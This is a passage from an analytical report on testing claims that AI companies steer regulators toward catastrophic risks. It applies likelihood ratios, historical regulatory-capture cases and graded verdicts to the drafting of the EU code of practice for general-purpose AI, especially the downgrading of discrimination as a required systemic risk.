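The numbers in these examples are invented, because nobody has measured how often sincere or steering companies do any of these things. The starting odds are also a matter of judgment. Fairfield and Charman warn that assigning such numbers in historical research is partly arbitrary, and they suggest trying several starting points:

| Evidence | Starting at 1 to 9 | Starting at 1 to 3 | Starting at even odds |
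|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The two weaker findings | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| The memo alone | 69% | 87% | 95% |
| All three | 84% | 94% | 98% |

Two people who start far apart will still disagree after the weaker findings, but after seeing the memo, both would think steering was more likely than not. The calculation is most useful for showing where they disagree. If one gives the timing of the pledge a ratio of 1.2 and the other gives it 5, they can stop arguing about the company's character and check how often companies announce pledges before votes.

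Failing to find a memo is only weak evidence against steering. By the figures above, an investigator would find none at 90 percent of steering companies and 99.5 percent of sincere ones, a ratio of about 0.9. That lowers the probability of steering only from 44 percent to about 42 percent. The evidence would be much stronger if the investigator had access to something like the tobacco archives, where such a memo would be likely to turn up if it existed.

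#### Findings that overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each finding adds new information. A well-known example of getting this wrong comes from the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons. A medical expert squared the estimated chance that an infant in a similar family would die of unexplained natural causes, and got 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. The Royal Statistical Society (2002) called the calculation invalid because it assumed the two deaths were independent. Brothers share genes and a home, so a family that has lost one child this way may be more likely to lose another.

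Findings from a single pledge also overlap. Suppose an investigator finds that weapons take up more of the text than the baseline would justify and jobs take up less, and gives each finding a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 4, which would raise the probability of steering from 25 percent to 57 percent. But a text dominated by weapons has little room for jobs, so the ratio for jobs should be close to 1 and the probability about 40 percent. Similarly, three news articles based on the same press release should count as one source.

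Fairfield and Charman's solution is to judge each new finding in light of those already counted. Once the investigator has accepted that the text is mostly about weapons, they ask how much more likely it is that jobs would get such a small share of the text if the company were steering regulators than if it sincerely believed what it wrote.

### How investigators go wrong

A single quotation cannot settle whether a company is steering regulators. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission could be useful to the railroads because it satisfied "the popular clamor" for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. As Carpenter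 and Moss point out, it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. An investigator who quotes an AI executive should also report how often that executive said the opposite.

Another mistake is to treat a lack of debate as evidence that a company suppressed it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from new competitors. Historians commonly attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found no evidence that the stations had applied improper pressure. The stations would not have needed to, because every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. An investigator who finds no debate on automated firing should check whether anyone asked for one before concluding that a company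 prevented it.

People also judge friends and opponents by different standards. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about regulatory capture in 41 Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents. Although all the groups received the same definition of capture, those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say it had occurred. Investigators can guard against this bias by removing company names before anyone judges the evidence, and by asking whether they would draw the same conclusion from the same finding about a company they admire.

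The last error is to define steering so that any conduct confirms it. The economist George Stigler wrote that researchers should deduce the "truly intended effects" of a policy from its actual effects. Roger Noll, another economist, warned that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them and can then blame them for it.

A critic who counts a company's support for a bill, its opposition and its silence all as evidence of steering has made an arithmetical mistake, which likelihood ratios help to expose. If a company is more likely to support a bill when it is steering than when it is sincere, it must be less likely to oppose the bill or stay silent when it is steering. Support would then have a likelihood ratio above 1, and opposition and silence taken together would have a ratio below 1.

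### Verdicts in four grades

A verdict of guilty or innocent would leave out much of what an investigator learns. In ProMarket, Carpenter describes regulatory capture as a spectrum from weak to strong and says society has not settled on measurements or warning signs for it. Steering can also come in degrees, but each degree of steering is a different claim that needs its own evidence.

| Verdict | What it means | Evidence required |
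|---|---|---|
| Selective emphasis | The company gives some risks more weight, and others less, than a baseline justifies | Coded texts covering everything the company published on safety in the period; a baseline chosen in advance; a similar result with another baseline |
| Advantageous emphasis | The company also stands to gain if officials share its priorities | A specific cost avoided or benefit gained, shown in bills, lobbying records or reports to investors |
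| Agenda effect | Officials' priorities moved the same way, partly because of the company | A change that began after the company's conduct, plus a comparison with a similar regulator or a step-by-step account of the decision |
| Intended steering | People at the company chose the emphasis in order to move officials' attention | Internal documents or testimony from people who took part |

A claim of steering requires all of the first three verdicts, but not the fourth. An investigator who finds a memo but no change in officials' priorities should call the case attempted steering. Philip Morris's plan in Vermont is an example.

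When a company makes a sacrifice because of the risk it stresses, such as canceling a product, that is evidence against an intent to steer regulators, but not against an effect on their agenda. Carpenter and Moss require intent before they diagnose capture. They accept that this will cause them to miss some cases, because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

### The costs of getting it wrong

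A false accusation could lead officials to dismiss a genuine warning. If they decide that talk of AI-aided weapons is a sales tactic, they may drop a rule that would have prevented an attack. Companies may also conclude that publishing a safety policy only gives critics something to use against them, and so publish less. Accusations can also steer regulators. An investor who wrongly persuades officials that a rival's warnings are a ploy moves those risks down the agenda, perhaps to his own advantage.

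If nobody notices real steering, people keep suffering from the neglected harm. Employers, for example, may keep using unfair software for years, and companies may have built their businesses around that software by the time legislators return to the subject. Wei and colleagues caution that accusing companies of having captured AI policy while the debate is still going on can be premature or counterproductive. That is a good reason to avoid the strongest verdict early on, but waiting until the debate is over would make the findings too late to affect the law.

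How sure one needs to be depends on what one plans to do. Acting on a suspicion makes sense if its probability is higher than this threshold:

> threshold = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly failing to act)

Suppose that publicly accusing a company of deliberate deception when it is innocent would do four times as much harm as staying silent when it is guilty. The threshold for accusing it is then 80 percent, and the 44 percent from the example is far too low. An unnecessary hearing on the neglected risk would do much less harm. If it does a quarter of the harm of missing a real case, the threshold for holding one is 20 percent. An official who puts the chance of steering at 44 percent therefore has good reason to hold a hearing on hiring software, and can do so without accusing anyone.

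## A full worked case: the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Critics say that AI companies steered the European Union away from addressing discrimination and other rights violations while it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The case is well suited to a full test because the Commission published each draft, so anyone can see which risks moved and when.

### The code and the people who wrote it

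The EU's AI Act, which came into force on August 1, 2024, sets binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act gives little detail on how, so the code provides it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that other companies must show compliance some other way.

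Signing is therefore mostly a choice about how to comply with an existing law. Companies could not use the code to forestall the Act, but they could try to influence what the Act would require of them in practice.

Thirteen outside experts wrote the code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Nine wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

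CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to November 14, 2024. The second followed on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The Commission published the final code on July 10, about ten weeks late.

About 1,000 people and organizations took part, but not on equal terms. Model providers could join the general working groups and also had their own workshops with the drafters, as did national governments. After the second draft, the European Commission scheduled the working groups for January 13 to 17, 2025, and the providers' workshop for the following week. With the third draft, the drafters said they planned extra workshops for civil society.

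Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups named. The groups also complained to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

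### A claim that evidence could refute

Birhane and colleagues write that the code "was diluted at each stage until protections for human rights were made optional". This names neither a company nor a risk, so an investigator has to narrow it:

Between December 19, 2024, and March 11, 2025, large AI developers persuaded the drafters, through workshops, written comments and meetings, to stop requiring an assessment of discrimination. The drafters still required assessments of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

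The drafters and the AI Office together are the regulator here. The period runs from the second draft to the third, because that is when discrimination moved.

The Act is the natural baseline, since it shows what legislators wanted before anyone drafted a code. The examples of systemic risk in Recital 110, part of the Act's introductory explanation, include weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The Delphi study can serve as a second baseline. Its experts thought discrimination about as likely as misalignment to do severe harm, though they were judging AI in general and the code covers only the most advanced models.

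### How the list changed

The table compares the European Commission's first draft, its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the third draft as quoted in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), and the final safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). "Required" means every signatory must treat the risk as systemic. "Must be considered" means a signatory must consider the risk but may decide it isn't systemic.

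| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyberattacks | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| AI that automates AI research | Required | Part of loss of control | Not a separate item | Part of loss of control |
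| Large-scale manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | Must be considered |
| Loss of privacy | May be added | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |
| Environmental harm | May be added | Must be considered | Optional | Must be considered |

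Discrimination went from required to optional in a single step, in March 2025, but the drafts did not get weaker at every stage. The second draft required companies to consider privacy, which the first had said they "may" add. The final code partly reversed the March change. It also names the concentration of power, which neither of the first two drafts listed.

The drafters moved discrimination from required to optional, but it would be wrong to say the same of "fundamental rights" as a whole. No draft required companies to treat privacy or child abuse material as a systemic risk. Manipulation stayed on the required list throughout, and it is partly a rights risk because the drafters defined it to include threats to democratic processes.

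#### How much the final code restored

The final code requires a signatory to list risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include risks to non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The signatory then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also reads the code as requiring companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, in addition to the four risks they must always assess.

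A company may rule out discrimination at the second step. The code gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it has a significant impact on the EU market, it can spread at scale, and it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small, old models can be biased too, so a company could argue that bias lacks the third characteristic. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reply that advanced models still discriminate but more covertly, which a company could choose to count as a new risk.

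Companies report their conclusions to the AI Office. If they routinely dismissed discrimination as not systemic, the duty to consider it would have little effect.

#### Where the short list came from

Four of the six risks in the first draft were already about weapons, cyberattacks or AI that people can't control. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, objected in December 2024 that the list was "inadequately focused on evidenced current risks to fundamental rights". The emphasis on catastrophic risks was therefore there before any company commented on a draft, though companies could have encouraged it in the consultation that closed in September 2024.

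AI companies may also have influenced the list without asking for anything. In the second draft, the drafters explained that when choosing risks they considered, among other things, whether AI companies, scientists or others had already shown that aspects of the risk could be assessed. A company that had spent two years publishing tests for weapons knowledge had helped that risk qualify. The required list does resemble the companies' own safety frameworks.

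Manipulation is the exception, because at least one company appears to have followed the regulator on this risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework in April 2025, then signed the code, which requires it to assess manipulation. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the code came out.

The same consideration should have favored the risk of discrimination, because researchers have tested models for bias for years. The drafters also looked at whether major international frameworks recognized a risk. One they named, the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, covers bias and discrimination. Discrimination satisfied both considerations in December and would have in March.

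### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The timing fits the claim, since the second draft was the last to require an assessment of discrimination. But the objection is general enough to apply to almost any of the draft's 21 commitments.

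The companies' best-known public complaints were about other subjects. CCIA Europe, a trade group for large technology companies, criticized the third draft's rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, still worried about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

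The final code kept a copyright chapter and outside evaluations, although a company can skip the evaluations if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies had publicly criticized both provisions much more than the requirement to test for discrimination, which the drafters removed. If industry pressure had decided what stayed in the code, we would expect the drafters to have weakened the most criticized provisions most. However, companies might have objected to the discrimination test privately, since few would want to be seen opposing it.

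At least one company, Hugging Face, objected to the selected risks from the first draft on. In *EU AI Act*, it asked for a focus on "risks that present more immediate concerns" and argued that the list would exclude smaller companies and researchers from developing AI. The drafters kept the four risks anyway. Companies did not share a single position, so anyone who claims industry pressure has to specify which companies they mean.

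#### What the meeting records can add

The Commission publishes logs of companies' meetings with technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, her advisers and the managers of the AI Office. A reader can use them to check whether companies met these officials more often between December and March than before. An increase would be weak evidence, because companies were also lobbying that winter about competition cases, online platforms and cloud computing.

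The logs have a bigger gap in this case because they cover Commission officials, not the outside experts who wrote the list. A company could have persuaded a drafter in a workshop or a phone call without leaving an entry. The best-documented opportunity is the providers' workshop in the week of January 20, but providers had workshops in other rounds too, including before discrimination moved. A workshop was therefore about as likely to take place whether or not the companies caused the change. Minutes of what the companies said there would be much more informative.

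IAPP quotes Virkkunen's praise for the final text: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." The stakeholders included civil society groups, and a commissioner trying to persuade companies to sign had reason to tell them the code suited them. The quote is therefore weak evidence that the code favored companies, though a critic could present it as an admission.

### The complaints about the third draft

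Lawmakers and campaigners objected within weeks. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues wrote *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) on behalf of the people who had negotiated the Act. The eight signatories included Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments. They said making the assessment of rights risks voluntary "was never the intention" of the agreement, and urged Virkkunen to reject any code that did so.

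The letter accuses the drafters of confusing two questions: whether a model is powerful or widespread enough to fall under the strictest rules, and which risks its provider must then assess. The negotiators believe that capabilities matter for the first question, and that once a model qualifies, its provider must deal with every serious risk it poses, including discrimination.

In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups described practical consequences of making some risks optional. A provider that didn't select one of these risks, for instance, could argue that it didn't need to share information about that risk with European companies building products on its model. An employer's software supplier might then learn nothing about the model's biases. CAIDP, a research group that took part in the drafting, also objected that the draft downgraded rights to "optional".

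These complaints show that the change mattered to people who knew the Act well, though they are weaker evidence of its cause. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues see the downgrade as a clear signal that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests", but a cautious reading of the law could have led to the same change.

### Other explanations for the March change

#### The Act's definition of systemic risk

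The drafters of the safety and security chapter gave a legal explanation. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the core of the Act's definition is "about the risk being specific to capabilities that match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties.

The Act's wording supports them. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, then lists the kinds of harm it can cause, including to fundamental rights. The negotiators' letter quotes the list of harms but not those opening words. But CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that Recital 110 expressly mentions discrimination and privacy. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital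 can't override the articles.

If the drafters are right, the code left out discrimination because the legislature already had, and Article 3(65) would be a better baseline than the recital. But the drafters narrowed a law they had no power to change if the negotiators are right.

The definition can't explain the timing, however, because both the definition and the drafters were the same in November, December and March. Something made the drafters apply the definition more strictly in the third draft, perhaps legal advice from the AI Office, their own second thoughts, or a company's argument that they found convincing. In the last case, the company would have influenced the list through open lobbying, even if its reading of the law was correct.

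#### The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, lending and policing, which require developers of those systems to check their data for bias. The drafters may have decided that employers' software was the right place to deal with discrimination. The second draft gives this idea some support, because its examples of the risk were high-stakes automated decisions and products built on top of a model.

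This leaves the supplier of the underlying model with less responsibility than the company that buys it, although the supplier may be the only one able to examine the training data. The high-risk rules may also take effect later than planned, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that the same two campaign groups blame that package largely on lobbying by technology companies. In March the drafters could not have known about the proposed delay, so it doesn't count against their good faith.

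#### Pressure from Washington and a wish to simplify

By the end of April 2025, the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. If the letter responded to the third draft, it cannot explain a change made in that draft. Earlier pressure might explain the change better. On February 11, a month before the third draft, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

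At a workshop for civil society groups on March 24, one participant described a need to reduce the demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report the remark, but the meeting's rules prevented them from naming the speaker. If the speaker was a drafter, the remark would suggest that economic worries played a part in the decision alongside the legal argument.

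The drafters were also simplifying the whole code. They cut the number of commitments from 21 to 18 and dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators. This simplification makes the loss of one risk less surprising, but it doesn't explain why that risk was discrimination.

Companies may have been behind some of this pressure, since they lobby in Washington too, but an investigator would need separate evidence of that. Without it, the political climate explains the move toward lighter rules at least as well as company lobbying does.

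### What the companies gained

The second draft required companies to define and justify an unacceptable level for every systemic risk they identified. Large-scale discrimination was on the required list, so a company would have had to write down how much discrimination was too much. Regulators could then have held the company to that level, and people suing the company might also have found it useful. The third draft made such levels mandatory only for the four risks that remained on the list.

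That is a specific gain, but nobody has published an estimate of its size. Many companies already test for bias, so the tests would have added little cost. The companies probably saved more from lower legal exposure.

### Who signed and what followed

The European Commission listed 26 signatories on August 1, 2025, the day before the duties took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. A later Commission list had 28 names. Since then, eight small organizations have left the list and one has joined, bringing the total to 21. The current list still includes all the large developers that signed, but no Chinese developers.

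Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The drafters had already stopped requiring an assessment of discrimination, but if this was a concession, it did not persuade Meta. The Act still applied to Meta, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

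xAI signed only the safety chapter. In the announcement, which The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, the company said that it "supports AI safety". Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the other chapters harmful. This is what we would expect of a company that finds duties about weapons and loss of control cheaper than duties to authors and publishers. It fits the general suspicion that some companies prefer rules on catastrophic risks. But xAI made its choice three weeks after the text was final, and the chapters it rejected were about copyright and transparency.

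xAI's later conduct also shows why the code is only part of the picture. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualized images of real people. Images of that kind are among the risks the code never required companies to treat as systemic, yet the Commission pursued the matter under another law. A study of the code alone would have missed this.

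The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on new general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, notes that models already on the market have another year. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

How the office handles different kinds of incident would help show whether its attention follows the short list. If one signatory's model was used in a large cyberattack and another's was found to discriminate on a large scale, an investigator could compare how soon the office acted on each and what it demanded. A slower response to the discrimination would suggest that the list influences the office, though discrimination also takes longer to prove.

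### Verdicts

The claim has several parts, and the evidence for them is unequal. The table uses the four grades of verdict where they apply.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Document that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination went from required to optional | True of the third draft; the final code partly reversed it | None, because the drafts are public |
| Other rights risks went from required to optional | False; no draft required companies to treat privacy or abuse images as systemic | None, for the same reason |
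| The final code favors a short list of mostly catastrophic risks | Selective emphasis, measured against Recital 110 and the Delphi study | A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the Act's definition excludes discrimination |
| Large developers gained from the change | Advantageous emphasis, of unknown size | A company's estimate of what the duty on discrimination would have cost |
| Industry pressure caused the change | Agenda effect possible but not shown | A company's request to drop discrimination, written between the second and third drafts, with the drafters' response |
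| Companies set out to turn officials away from discrimination | Intended steering not shown | Internal messages in which executives plan it |

Evidence on the fifth part of the claim could also clear the companies. If it turned out that the AI Office had advised the drafters before the January workshop that discrimination fell outside the Act's definition, the companies' comments at the workshop would matter much less. The late access that Nemitz and Oueslati describe is poor evidence for this part, because the rights risks regained some prominence between the third draft and the final code.

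EU law lets citizens and residents request some of these documents from the Commission. The papers it holds should include the written submissions on the second draft, any minutes of the providers' workshop and any legal advice from the AI Office. The Commission can refuse in order to protect legal advice or commercial interests. The law probably doesn't cover notes that the outside drafters kept to themselves, so an investigator should also interview the nine people who wrote the safety chapter and ask each separately who first proposed removing discrimination from the list.
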